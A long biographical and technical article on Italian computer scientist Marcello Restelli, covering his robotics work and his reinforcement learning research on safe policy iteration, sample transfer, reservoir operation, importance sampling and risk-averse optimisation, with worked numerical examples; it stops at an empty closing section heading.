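# Marcello Restelli: career and research in reinforcement learning

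## Education and early research, 2000 to 2011

Marcello Restelli, born in Busto Arsizio near Milan in 1975, is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at Politecnico di Milano. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. His best-known contribution is safe policy iteration, a method that guarantees that a learning step does not make performance worse. His Politecnico di Milano staff page, *Restelli Marcello*, lists robotics, finance, autonomous vehicles and water management as the main fields of application.

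### Basic concepts of reinforcement learning

The program that learns is called the agent. The standard model of its task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), rewards, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count less the later they come.

Suppose a toy reservoir is either full or low. When it is full, the operator can make a large release, which earns 10 and leaves the reservoir low, or a small release, which earns 6 and leaves it full. When it is low, the operator can only wait one step for it to fill, which earns nothing. Transitions are certain in this example, though they are random in most real tasks. The discount factor is 0.9.

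A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Starting from full, the policy "always make the large release" earns 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on. Its expected return, the average discounted sum of rewards, is 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 + …, or 52.63. The value function gives the expected return from every state, which is 52.63 from full and 47.37 from low. If the operator makes one small release from full and then goes back to the old policy, the expected return is 6 + 0.9 × 52.63 = 53.37, the action value of the small release. An action's advantage is how much better it is in a given state than the policy's average behaviour there, so the small release has an advantage of 53.37 − 52.63 = 0.74.

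Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The advantage in the evaluation above was positive, so the improvement step switches to the small release, and the return from full rises to 60. A second evaluation gives the large release an advantage of −1.4, so the algorithm stops. Policy gradient methods change the policy in smaller steps. If the policy makes the small release with probability θ, then at θ = 0.5 the return from full is 55.17 and its slope with respect to θ is positive, so the method raises θ. At θ = 0.6 the return is 55.88.

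### Robots and football

Restelli received his laurea in computer engineering in 2000 and his doctorate in information engineering in 2004, both from Politecnico di Milano, where his advisor was the roboticist Andrea Bonarini. The laurea was then the long Italian first degree, and Restelli translates it as an M.S. on his homepage. According to his curriculum vitae, his laurea thesis dealt with an architecture for adaptive cooperation between different types of autonomous agents, and his doctoral thesis, "A Multi-Agent Learning for Multi-Agent Systems", dealt with learning in groups of agents. In 2000 he also worked as a research assistant at the Università di Milano-Bicocca on localisation, which means working out where a mobile robot is.

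Robot football combined both subjects. RoboCup is an international competition whose stated aim is a robot team able to play the human world champions in 2050 (Politecnico di Milano, *Milan Robocup team*). The Milan Robocup Team, run jointly by the Politecnico and Milano-Bicocca, started in 2001 after an Italian national team that had come second in the 1999 competition broke up. VareseNews' *I miei robot sfideranno gli uomini nel 2050* (2003) described robots 50 centimetres square and at most 80 high, playing four a side in ten-minute halves. Restelli helped build them. *Fun2Mas* (Bonarini, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2002) lists what the team had to work out: the electronics, all-round vision, and how to blend simple behaviours using fuzzy rules (rules that can hold to a degree), coordinate the players and adapt the team's behaviour. The researchers reused most of the modules for surveillance,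 mapping and document delivery.

A robot that does not know where it stands cannot cooperate with anyone, and Restelli's main early contribution dealt with that. Restelli, Sorrenti and Marchese (2003), in *MUREA*, look for the robot's pose, meaning its two coordinates on the field and the direction it faces. Their method works from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the space of possible poses into large cells, each a circle on the field combined with a range of directions.
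2. For each thing the camera detects, such as a white point, add one vote to every cell that contains some pose from which a white line on the map would produce that point.
3. Keep the cells whose votes exceed a set percentage of the highest count.
4. Replace each of these with 21 cells of half the size, which together cover slightly more than the old one, so that a pose near its border does not get lost.
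5. Repeat until the cells are small enough, the votes scatter or time runs out, then average the best adjoining cells, weighted by votes.

In one test with 58 detections, the search narrowed from cells 320 centimetres in radius to cells of 5 centimetres and ended about 5 centimetres and 1 degree from the true pose. It checked 702 cells, compared with about a million for a uniform fine grid. The average error over all the tests was 5.63 centimetres and 0.72 degrees. The method can also give a rougher answer whenever the robot needs one. But the tests were done at measured positions on a partly built field, and the search took 367 milliseconds on a computer of the time. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 37 centimetres in that time. Restelli and his co-authors had not yet optimised the code and expected large speed-ups. A later version, described on the Milan Robocup Team's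 *MUREA* page, gives more weight to detections that are reliable and that rule out many alternatives.

The publication list in Restelli's CV up to 2004 is nearly all on sensing, localisation and architectures for cooperation, and includes a motion sensor made from two optical computer mice. From 2005 most of the papers are on reinforcement learning, including how to divide a large state space adaptively, how to combine fuzzy rules with learned action values, and how self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. Cooperation links the two periods, since his laurea thesis already required strategies that adapt. He also continued to work on robots. He and his colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a wheeled pendulum robot in 2008, and he co-authored *Milan Robocup Team 2009* with Bonarini, Furlan and others.

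### Posts and first doctoral students

After his doctorate, Restelli spent four years as a research assistant at the Politecnico, working on communities of mobile and fixed agents (2004–2005), fuzzy control of industrial actuators (2005–2006), and reliable systems for cooperative design over networks (2006–2008). He became *ricercatore di ruolo* in 2008 and *ricercatore confermato* in 2011. In his CV, both titles are translated as "assistant professor", which may mislead readers used to the American system. *Ricercatore*, literally "researcher", was the rank below associate professor. *Di ruolo* means that the post was on the permanent staff, and *confermato* means that the university had confirmed him in it.

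Restelli began supervising doctoral students a year after finishing his own doctorate, and he supervised the first two jointly with Bonarini. Alessandro Lazaric (2005–2008) wrote on knowledge transfer in reinforcement learning and went to INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, in Lille. He and Restelli kept publishing together, and Politecnico di Milano's *Restelli, Marcello* lists a joint paper from 2020. Enrique Munoz de Cote (2005–2009) wrote on learning among several agents with social motives. He left for a post-doctoral position at Southampton, according to The Org's *Enrique Munoz de Cote*. He was later an associate professor at INAOE, a Mexican research institute (University of Cambridge, *Dr Enrique Munoz de Cote*), and also worked at the Cambridge company PROWLER.io, later Secondmind. He gives his position there as director of machine learning (Munoz de Cote,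 *Enrique Munoz de Cote*). After these jobs he co-founded Mutable Tactics, which develops AI for the defence industry.

### Transfer of samples between tasks

Each trial on a robot takes time and wears out parts. Lazaric's thesis addressed this problem by letting the agent reuse experience from earlier tasks. In *Transfer of Samples in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lazaric, Restelli and Bonarini (2008) reused this experience in its rawest form, as single samples. A sample records a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward.

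The samples are the input to fitted Q-iteration, an existing algorithm that learns from a fixed batch of data. In the toy reservoir example, the first round sets each action value equal to the immediate reward, so the large release (10) has a higher value than the small one (6). The second round adds to each reward 0.9 times the best value found so far in the next state. The large release stays at 10 because it leads to the low state, whose value is still 0. The small release rises to 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 and now has the higher value. Each further round accounts for one more future step. A table can't hold a value for every state when states are continuous, so a regression method fits a function to the samples in each round.

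Adding samples from other tasks to the batch can help, but it can also do harm if those tasks behave differently, which is called negative transfer. Lazaric and his co-authors guard against it with two measures. One of them, compliance, estimates how probable the new task's samples would be if an old task had produced them. The algorithm compares each new sample with old samples that have a similar state and action. It checks whether the old displacement, applied to the new starting state, would end near the state actually reached, and whether the rewards are close. If a boat moved from 50 to 53 in the new task and from 52 to 55 in the old one, both displacements are 3, so they match exactly. More similar old samples count for more. The average over all new samples is the old task's compliance, and each old task contributes samples in proportion to it.

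Relevance then decides which samples to take from within an old task. With λ the sample's own normalised compliance with the new task and d its average distance from the nearest new samples, relevance is

ρ = exp(−((λ − 1)/d)²).

If λ is 0.5 and the nearest new samples are at distance d = 0.25, an old sample's relevance is 0.02 and it will almost never be drawn. If they are at d = 2, its relevance is 0.94. The algorithm therefore accepts an old sample unless there is evidence against it nearby. The authors acknowledge that this is a gamble, but in regions the agent has not yet visited, they prefer trusting a task that has matched well elsewhere to having no data.

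They tested this on a simulated boat that must cross a river with a current and reach a quay, avoiding sandbanks that slow it down. One old task had the same current, one of the two sandbanks, and both the right quay and a wrong one. The other had the opposite current and a quay elsewhere. Samples drawn at random from both brought no significant gain. With 200 samples from the new task, compliance assigned 93% of the transfer to the similar task, and performance improved, although many trajectories still crossed the sandbank missing from that task or ended at the wrong quay. Relevance filtered out most of the samples behind those errors. Total reward during learning was then 75.3% better than without transfer. The gain was 59.5% when they drew five old tasks at random, with varying sandbanks and quays.

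Transferring samples has an advantage over copying a finished policy, because a small change in a task can alter the best policy everywhere while leaving nearly all the samples valid. However, all the evidence comes from one simulated river, and the random tasks all shared the new task's current. The paper does not compare the method with other transfer methods, on the ground that those relied on different learning algorithms. The method also requires tasks to have the same states and actions.

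Three years later, Lazaric and Restelli (2011) gave the subject a theoretical basis in *Transfer from Multiple MDPs*. In their analysis, transferring more samples reduces the error caused by scarce data, but samples from distant tasks add an error of their own, so transfer beats learning from scratch only while that added error stays small. Restelli's group returned to the problem in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which credits the 2008 paper and another from the same year with proposing, almost simultaneously, the transfer of single samples.

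### Operating a water reservoir

Restelli also applied fitted Q-iteration outside robotics. With Andrea Castelletti, Stefano Galelli and Rodolfo Soncini-Sessa, water-systems researchers at the Politecnico, he published *Tree-based reinforcement learning for optimal water reservoir operation* in *Water Resources Research* in 2010. A dam operator's problem fits the MDP well. A release brings an immediate reward and also changes what the operator can do next, as Pianosi, Castelletti and colleagues (2011) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Water System Management*.

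Engineers had long used stochastic dynamic programming for this, which computes a value for every point on a grid of states. The grid grows very quickly: 50 levels per variable make 2,500 points with two variables and 125,000 with three. The method also needs an explicit model of every transition and its costs. Tree-based fitted Q-iteration, the method in the article's title, goes about it differently:

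1. Collect a batch of samples. For a dam, the state might be the stored volume and the time of year, the action the amount released, and the reward a penalty for floods or shortages.
2. Run the rounds of fitted Q-iteration on the batch, exactly as in the toy example.
3. At each round, fit the action values with a large set of randomised regression trees. Each tree splits the samples into small groups and predicts the average of a group; the average over the trees gives a continuous function that also covers storage levels absent from the batch.
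4. In each state, choose the release with the highest action value.

The trees generalise between neighbouring states, so the method does not need a value at every point of a dense grid. It learns from samples of transitions, whereas dynamic programming needs a formula for them. If the records contain no rare floods or untried releases, someone has to simulate them, and the policy then depends on how good the simulation is.

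A single reward is also awkward for reservoirs, because it requires deciding how much flooding is worth how much irrigation. Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli explain in *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems* that the usual approach is to choose many weightings of the objectives and solve a separate problem for each. They made the weights an extra input to the action-value function, so that one training run yields policies for every weighting. In *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration for multi-objective Markov decision processes*, Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli (2013) applied this method to the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam and compared it with the single-objective version. The multi-objective method produced the whole range of compromises with no additional computation.

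Castelletti has since continued the work with other co-authors. In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies*, Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025) used the learning algorithm to select which weather and river forecasts a reservoir policy should use. It favoured the more accurate short-range forecasts over longer-range ones that would be more informative to the operator if they were reliable.

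## Learning steps guaranteed not to worsen performance, from 2012

Fitted Q-iteration and policy iteration both choose actions by comparing estimated values, and estimates made from samples contain errors. In 2012 Matteo Pirotta began a doctorate under Restelli and Luca Bascetta, and the three studied how such errors affect an agent when it changes its policy. They addressed the problem by limiting each change to a size that they could prove would not lower expected return.

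### Why policy iteration can make things worse

With exact values, every round of policy iteration produces a policy at least as good as the last. Errors in the estimated values break this guarantee, because the improvement step gives all the probability to the action with the highest estimate (the "greedy" choice), however small its lead. Under the best policy for the toy reservoir, the large release is only 1.4 worse than the small one. If the operator overrates the large release by 1.5, the algorithm switches to it and the return drops from 60 to 52.63. Later evaluations may correct the mistake and then repeat it.

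The same thing happens in a well-known test with four states in a row, where the agent moves left or right and earns 1 for entering either of the middle two. The best policy heads for the middle. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) approximated the action values with quadratic curves and ran ordinary policy iteration. It kept switching between two equally poor policies, one that goes left in the first state and right everywhere else, and its mirror image.

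Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a remedy called conservative policy iteration. The new policy follows the greedy policy with probability a and the old policy with probability 1 − a. A small a keeps the new policy in states similar to those the old one visits. This matters because the agent averaged its advantages over the old policy's states, and those averages are a poor guide to a policy that visits different ones. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average advantage A for the greedy policy, the weight a = (1 − γ)²A/(4γ) guarantees an improvement, where γ is the discount factor. But the formula assumes the worst case for everything except A, so a is usually tiny.

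### The 2013 bound

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, kept the mixing and replaced most of the worst-case constants with properties of the two policies at hand. Their bound on the improvement is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ A/(1 − γ) − γDS/(2(1 − γ)²).

- π is the current policy, π′ the new one, and J the expected return.
- A is the average advantage of π′ over π. In each state, average the advantages of the actions using the probabilities of π′. Then average over states, weighting each by the discounted share of time that π spends there.
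- D is the distance between the policies. In each state, add up the absolute differences between their action probabilities, and take the largest sum over all states. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 if in some state they have no action in common.
- S is the spread of the advantages, the gap between the state where π′ gains most over π and the state where it gains least.

The derivation has three steps:

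1. Start from an exact identity due to Kakade and Langford: the improvement equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, with states weighted by the visits of the new policy. Nobody knows those visits without running the new policy.
2. Use the old policy's visits instead. The error is at most the distance between the two sets of visits times S/2. Only the spread matters because both sets of weights add up to 1, so an advantage common to all states cancels out.
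3. Bound the distance between the visits by γD/(1 − γ). A different action now leads to different states later, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) adds up these later effects.

When π′ is a mixture with weight a, A, D and S all shrink in proportion to a, so the gain grows with a and the penalty with a². For example, if the guaranteed improvement is 0.2a − 2a², it peaks at 0.005 when a = 0.05 and falls to zero at a = 0.1. A larger weight may still improve the policy, but the bound no longer guarantees it. In general, the best weight is (1 − γ)A/(γDS), capped at 1, with A, D and S measured for a complete switch (a = 1).

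The first switch in the toy reservoir, from large releases to small ones, shows how much the choice of bound matters. For this switch, A is 0.388, D is 2 and S is 0.737. The third row uses a 2021 refinement that averages the policy distance over states, which reduces D to 1.05.

| Rule | Weight on the new policy | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
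| Safe policy iteration, 2013 bound | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| Safe policy iteration, 2021 bound | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.221 |
| Complete switch (exact values) | 1 | no loss | 7.37 |

The 2013 weight is 271 times the conservative one but still far below the weight for a complete switch, which in this case would have been both safe and best.

### Two algorithms and their tests

The 2013 paper presents two algorithms based on the bound. Unique-parameter safe policy iteration (USPI) uses one weight for all states, computed as above. The other, later renamed per-state-parameter safe policy iteration (SSPI), gives each state its own weight. SSPI leaves the policy unchanged in states where the target policy has no advantage. In all other states, it moves the policy as far towards the target as a shared limit on the change in probabilities allows. It raises that limit until the added penalty outweighs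 the added gain. Individual weights make the full bound hard to maximise, so SSPI uses a looser one. Both algorithms stop when they can no longer guarantee an improvement.

Pirotta and colleagues tested the algorithms on Blackjack and on chain walks, which are longer versions of the row of four states. Metelli and colleagues repeated and extended the tests eight years later, and the figures here are from those runs. On a chain of 50 states with exact values and a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary policy iteration found the best policy in one iteration, while USPI took 44 and SSPI more than 100. With the looser bound, USPI needed almost 300, so its speed came from the better bound. Conservative policy iteration approaches the optimum slowly and never exactly reaches it.

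The order changed when values were estimated from samples. On the chain with four states and two actions, with a discount factor of 0.5 and the strictest accuracy setting, conservative policy iteration stopped after 262 iterations on average, USPI after 16.5 and SSPI after 15. Only SSPI reached the best possible return of 1.8, while the other two stopped at about 1.6. SSPI collected 13.3 million transitions per iteration, against 1.9 million for the others. Even on this small problem, a whole run took about 199 million transitions for SSPI, 32 million for USPI and 507 million for conservative policy iteration.

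The Blackjack test had 260 states and a deliberately poor set of target policies. The 2013 version had two, which both stand on 20 but otherwise mostly choose opposite actions. The 2021 version added a third that sometimes doubles the stake. Ordinary policy iteration jumped between the three, while USPI and conservative policy iteration settled on a mixture of them. SSPI learned faster and found better policies because it can follow different targets in different states. USPI would need about 10⁷³ target policies to have the same freedom.

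### What the 2021 article added

Besides the tighter bound, the article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* contains a proof that USPI reaches the best policy in a finite number of iterations if every policy has some probability of visiting every state and only one policy is optimal. As the current policy nears its target, the distance D shrinks along with the advantage, so the steps do not have to shrink and the last one can go all the way to the target. Conservative policy iteration cannot take such a step because its weight is always below 1. A similar result holds with estimated values, but the accuracy it requires depends on properties of the task that the agent does not know.

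The article also introduced a third algorithm, SASPI, with a separate weight for every action in every state, and calculated how many samples each algorithm needs for a single guaranteed step. The authors tested SASPI on a "prison", a five-by-five grid where the agent must avoid the walls and a trap in the centre while random moves throw it off course. SASPI did best of the safe algorithms, but it collected 260,050 transitions per iteration, compared with 10,000 for USPI. These runs did not use the sample sizes that the theory prescribes, because that would have meant comparing an impractical number of policies. The results therefore show that the update rule works well, but the guarantee did not cover them.

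### From policy iteration to policy gradients

A policy gradient method has to choose how far to move the parameters, rather than how much of a greedy policy to mix in. In *Adaptive Step-Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (NIPS 2013), Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta chose the step that maximises a lower bound on the improvement. They worked with Gaussian policies, which draw a continuous action, such as a motor force, from a bell curve. The distance between two such policies is hard to compute, so they bounded it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The guaranteed gain is again a linear term minus a quadratic one.

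The slope is an estimate, however, and a bad estimate can point the wrong way. Matteo Papini, a later doctoral student, addressed this problem with Pirotta and Restelli in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (NIPS 2017). They chose the step size together with the batch size, which is the number of trial runs the agent makes before each update. Suppose that n runs determine the slope of 0.2 in the earlier bound, 0.2a − 2a², to within 1/√n. After 25 runs the error may be as large as the slope, so no step is safe. After 100 runs the slope is at least 0.1, which guarantees a gain of 0.00125. After 400 runs the guaranteed gain is 0.0028, a little over twice as much for four times the data. The guaranteed gain per run is highest at 100 runs.

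In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, the same three authors extended the guarantees from Gaussian policies to a wide class of parametric ones and derived new limits on how much gradient estimates vary. From these they obtained step-size and batch-size schedules under which, with high probability, no update lowers expected return.

### Are the steps too small?

One objection to such guarantees is that they make learning very slow, and much of the evidence for this comes from the researchers' own work. The penalty in the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, so it becomes severe when distant rewards matter. Metelli and colleagues set γ to 0.8 in the Blackjack test to reduce what they called the "over-conservative behavior" of the penalty.

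The spread S is hard to estimate, so the sampled version of USPI replaces it with a theoretical maximum. In the toy reservoir, this brings the first weight back down to 0.0001, the same as in conservative policy iteration, though later steps grow because D shrinks. By the article's sample-size formula, the algorithm would need about 350,000 runs of 77 steps each to show with 90% confidence that the small release is an improvement, even though the problem has only two states.

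Metelli and colleagues reply that a complete switch is safe only when the values are exact, and that their methods are for cases where they are not. They also point out that the algorithms have no step size to tune. A fixed mixing weight did well in their own tests. On the four-state chain with quadratic curves, a weight of 0.5 reached the best policy very quickly and without oscillating. In the prison, a weight of 0.05 also learned fast, although it ended slightly below SASPI. But they had found these weights by trying several values. Doing so in a simulator does little harm, but on a real dam or robot it means running policies that may be worse, which the guarantee is meant to prevent.

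Trust region policy optimization, published by John Schulman and colleagues in 2015, gives up the guarantee of improvement to allow larger steps. It starts from a bound of the same family, building on Kakade and Langford, and Metelli and colleagues list it among the works that adopted the divergence-based form from the 2013 policy-gradient paper. Schulman and his co-authors noted that the penalty their theory prescribed would make the steps very small, so they replaced it with a fixed limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies. The method then takes useful steps with large neural networks, but the proof of improvement no longer applies to the algorithm as run. For most uses in simulation, this compromise has worked better than keeping the guarantee. The strict version remains attractive in the uncommon cases where a single bad policy would do serious damage and data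 are plentiful.

More recent work has tried to narrow the gap. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) gives guarantees for each step when a fitted function replaces a table of values. In an inventory-control task, its main algorithm learned faster and found better policies than approximate versions of both conservative and safe policy iteration. Classical methods for safe policy improvement need data on every action in every state, so they do not suit large or continuous spaces. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses this limitation by restricting each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy and combining this with a learned model of the environment.

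### What "safe" means here

In all of this work, a safe update is one that does not lower expected return. *Safe Policy Optimization* (Papini, 2020), a thesis supervised by Restelli, motivates the research with the physical damage that trial and error can do outside simulation. The guarantee addresses only part of that danger, because expected return is an average and includes only what the reward function measures. Suppose a new reservoir policy improves irrigation by 2 per season but raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point. If the reward function values a flood at −100, the average rises by 1 and the update counts as safe. If the true value should be −1,000, the update is a mistake, and no bound on expected return will reveal it. The guarantee also does not forbid any particular action, even during learning. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* states this explicitly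 and describes its setting as one in which a single reward signal encodes both the goals and the dangers.

Other researchers use "safe" to mean that the agent respects certain limits whatever the reward. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) takes the margin by which the policy satisfies each constraint and adds the logarithm of that margin to the expected return. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the learning process from violating the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* applies a modified form of this barrier to constraints that must hold during training as well as in use. These methods address only harms that someone has listed as constraints, so they too depend on that list being right.

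### The log barrier as a guard on exploration

Restelli has since used the log barrier himself, for a different purpose. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *How Log-Barrier Helps Exploration in Policy Optimization*, study the bandit problem, an MDP with a single state in which the agent repeatedly picks one of K actions with random rewards. In a standard policy gradient method for this problem, the gradient for an action's parameter is proportional to the action's current probability. If early bad luck makes the best action very unlikely, the gradient that should make it likely again almost disappears. Earlier proofs that the method finds the best action assumed that this doesn't happen.

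Cesani and his co-authors add a barrier term, (1/η) Σ log π(a), to the expected reward. Here π(a) is the probability of action a, the sum runs over all K actions, and a larger η makes the barrier weaker. The barrier pushes each action's parameter by (1 − Kπ(a))/η, which is positive when the action's probability is below 1/K. If there are 100 actions, η is 2,000, and a best action has fallen to a probability of 0.001 but pays 0.1 more than the policy earns on average, the ordinary push on its parameter is 0.0001 and the barrier adds 0.00045.

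Under the old assumption, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, as in earlier work. Without the assumption, the method still converges, but the number of samples proven sufficient grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the error multiplies it by 128. Other log-barrier methods have better worst-case rates, but they use extra techniques such as clipping the probabilities. Cesani and colleagues suspect that their analysis is too pessimistic, and their simulations support this. With 100 and with 1,000 actions, averaged over 100 runs, the new method found the best action while the unmodified one settled on a worse policy. However, those runs used a learning rate of 0.1, while the worst-case theorem requires a rate that shrinks with the cube of the error.

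The barrier causes some loss of performance because it never lets the policy become fully deterministic, and η has to be large enough to keep that loss small. The paper contains no guarantee for individual steps, so it does not directly extend safe policy iteration. Unlike the bounds from 2013 to 2021, which protect the agent from steps that worsen its performance, the barrier protects it from settling too early on a mediocre action, which can happen even if every step is an improvement.

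### Pirotta's later career

Pirotta completed his doctorate in 2015 with a thesis titled "Reinforcement Learning: from Theory to Algorithms". Restelli's CV lists two awards for it in 2016: an honourable mention for the EurAI Distinguished Dissertation Award (a European prize for theses in AI) and the Prize for Engineering and Technology of the Dimitri N. Chorafas Foundation. The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence also recognised the master's theses of Alessio Pecorino and Daniele Calandriello, who co-wrote the 2013 paper. Pecorino and Pirotta received an honourable mention in 2013, and Calandriello won the award for the best thesis in 2014.

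After a post-doctoral position at the Politecnico, Pirotta spent almost two years at INRIA in Lille, where Lazaric had gone before him. By 2021 he was at Facebook AI Research in Paris. He continued to publish with Restelli after leaving Milan. His research now covers reinforcement learning, transfer and online learning.

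## Doctoral students and work on risk and exploration, from 2017

In his CV from about 2018, Restelli lists five doctoral students who started between 2014 and 2017, more than he had supervised in the ten years before. Davide Tateo, whom he supervised with Bonarini, began in 2014 and applied reinforcement learning to robot games. Carlo D'Eramo began in 2015 and worked on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Papini, Alberto Maria Metelli and Andrea Tirinzoni all began in 2017, and Tirinzoni worked on transfer between tasks, as Lazaric had.

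Papini wrote his 2020 thesis on safe policy optimisation. According to his homepage, *About me*, he then held a post-doctoral position at UPF in Barcelona and returned to the Politecnico as an assistant professor. He may now work at the University of Milan, since its archive singles out his name in the entry for *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2020).

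Metelli stayed in Milan. He received his doctorate with honours in March 2021 for a thesis on tasks in which the environment can also be adjusted. The thesis won the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence's Marco Cadoli prize for the best Italian thesis in the field. The *Our Team* page of the Politecnico's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory (AIRLab) lists him as an assistant professor and a co-founder of the company ML cube.

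Mirco Mutti did his doctoral research on exploration without rewards with Restelli, but received his doctorate from the University of Bologna in 2023. By January 2026 he was at the Technion in Haifa, according to *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026). Marco Mussi, a later student, worked from 2020 to 2024 on algorithms that learn to set prices and advertising bids while in use. Lazaric was one of the two reviewers of his thesis, according to Mussi's CV. Mussi is now also an assistant professor at the Politecnico.

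### Learning from another policy's data

A policy gradient method normally discards its data after each update, because the next gradient needs samples from the new policy. Importance sampling lets the agent reuse old data. Suppose the operator of the toy reservoir has been making the small release half the time and wants to know how a policy that makes it 90% of the time would perform. Each recorded small release counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each large release 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times.

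The trouble is that a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the estimate. In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Papini, Francesco Faccio and Restelli therefore maximised a lower bound instead of the estimate itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no lower than

estimate − R√((1 − δ)d/(δN)).

Here N is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest possible absolute value of the return, and d is the average squared weight, which is 1 when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The agent collects a batch of runs, adjusts the policy to increase this bound until it stops rising, and then collects more data.

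In the reservoir example, d is 1.64. With 1,000 single decisions and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 12% of R. But the weights of successive decisions multiply, so over runs of ten such decisions d reaches about 141. The penalty then exceeds R, and the bound is no longer useful. Long tasks therefore need small policy changes or a lot of data.

The paper was one of 30 chosen for oral presentation from 4,858 submissions to NeurIPS 2018, according to Restelli's homepage. Two follow-ups that pool data from several sources appeared in 2019 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. In the first, Papini, Metelli, Lorenzo Lupo and Restelli reused data from all earlier policies and tried policies whose return might plausibly be high. Uncertainty therefore encouraged exploration, whereas the 2018 bound had penalised uncertainty. In the second, Tirinzoni, Mattia Salvini and Restelli reweighted runs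 from other tasks.

Importance sampling can also guide the choice of policy for collecting data. Suppose a policy takes a certain action 1% of the time, earning 100, and otherwise earns nothing. Its average reward is 1, but most small batches of data don't include the action. If a second policy always takes the action, each sample has weight 0.01 and contributes exactly 1, so a single sample gives the correct average. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) applies this principle to actor-critic methods, which learn a value function alongside the policy. The ideal collecting policy is difficult to find because it depends on rewards the agent doesn't yet know.

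### Adjusting the environment as well

Metelli's thesis grew out of *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, which he, Mutti and Restelli presented at ICML in 2018. An ordinary MDP has fixed transition probabilities, but a configurable one lets someone alter some of them within limits, as a racing team sets up a car to suit its driver.

A channel could bring extra water into the toy reservoir, so that after a large release it stays full with probability q. Without the channel, the best policy is to make small releases, with an expected return of 60. Opening the channel to q = 0.5 does not help this policy, which never makes a large release. Switching to large releases without the channel lowers the return to 52.63, but making both changes raises it to 68.97. An algorithm that improves the policy and the environment in turn, accepting only changes that help, would stay at 60.

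The 2018 paper's algorithm, safe policy-model iteration, extends the mixing used in safe policy iteration. It moves partway towards a better policy and partway towards a better environment, choosing a separate weight for each to maximise the guaranteed gain. It considers both changes together but still relies on local improvements, so the starting point can matter, as it does in the example. Metelli, Emanuele Ghelfi and Restelli extended the framework to continuous environments in 2019.

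### Reward volatility

The methods described so far all maximise the average return. Researchers who wanted to account for risk had mostly measured how much the total return varies. But an investment bank has to monitor the risk of its positions every day, as Bisi and colleagues noted in their 2019 preprint, and a good result at the end of the year doesn't help if heavy losses in March have already forced it to sell.

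They therefore measured risk by reward volatility, the variance of the reward at single steps:

ν² = E[(r − J)²].

Here r is the reward at a step and J is the average reward per step. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight in both averages. The agent maximises J − λν², where λ sets how strongly it avoids risk. For example, one policy might give a reward of 1 at every step, while another gives 0 or 2.4 with equal chance. The second has a higher average, 1.2, but a volatility of 1.44. It scores 1.2 − 1.44λ and the steady policy scores 1, so the steady policy scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.14.

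Volatility also limits the variance of the return, which is at most ν²/(1 − γ)², so low volatility guarantees a predictable return. With γ = 0.9, the limit for the second policy is 144. The variance reaches that limit if a single coin toss at the start decides all the rewards, because the return is then either 0 or 24. If there is a new toss at every step, good and bad steps partly cancel out and the variance is only 7.6. A policy with a predictable return can still have high volatility. For example, the toy reservoir's policy of large releases earns 10, 0, 10, 0 with certainty, so its return never varies, but its reward volatility is 24.9.

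The objective has an awkward feature, which is that J changes whenever the policy does. An ordinary algorithm expects the reward for a given step to stay the same. Bisi and colleagues dealt with this in trust region volatility optimization, an adaptation of trust region policy optimization:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average reward J.
2. Replace each reward r with r − λ(r − J)², keeping J fixed.
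3. Estimate the advantages from these adjusted rewards.
4. Update the policy within a limit on how far it may move, then start again with a new J.

Keeping J fixed is a cautious approximation. A variance is smallest when measured around its own mean, so measuring the new policy's rewards around the old mean can only overstate the risk, by the square of the difference between the means. If the agent moves from the steady policy to the variable one with λ = 0.1, the adjusted rewards average 1.052, while the true score is 1.056. Both are above the steady policy's score of 1. Any improvement in the adjusted average is therefore a real improvement in the objective, and this allows guarantees like those in safe policy iteration to extend to risk. As with ordinary trust region policy optimization, the full guarantee does not cover the algorithm as run.

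The researchers tested the method in two financial environments built from real market data. The paper appeared in a special track on AI in financial technology at IJCAI 2020, a general AI conference. The method needs a specially adapted algorithm. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) instead reformulated risk-averse problems so that ordinary algorithms could solve them.

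### Hedging options, and a later objection

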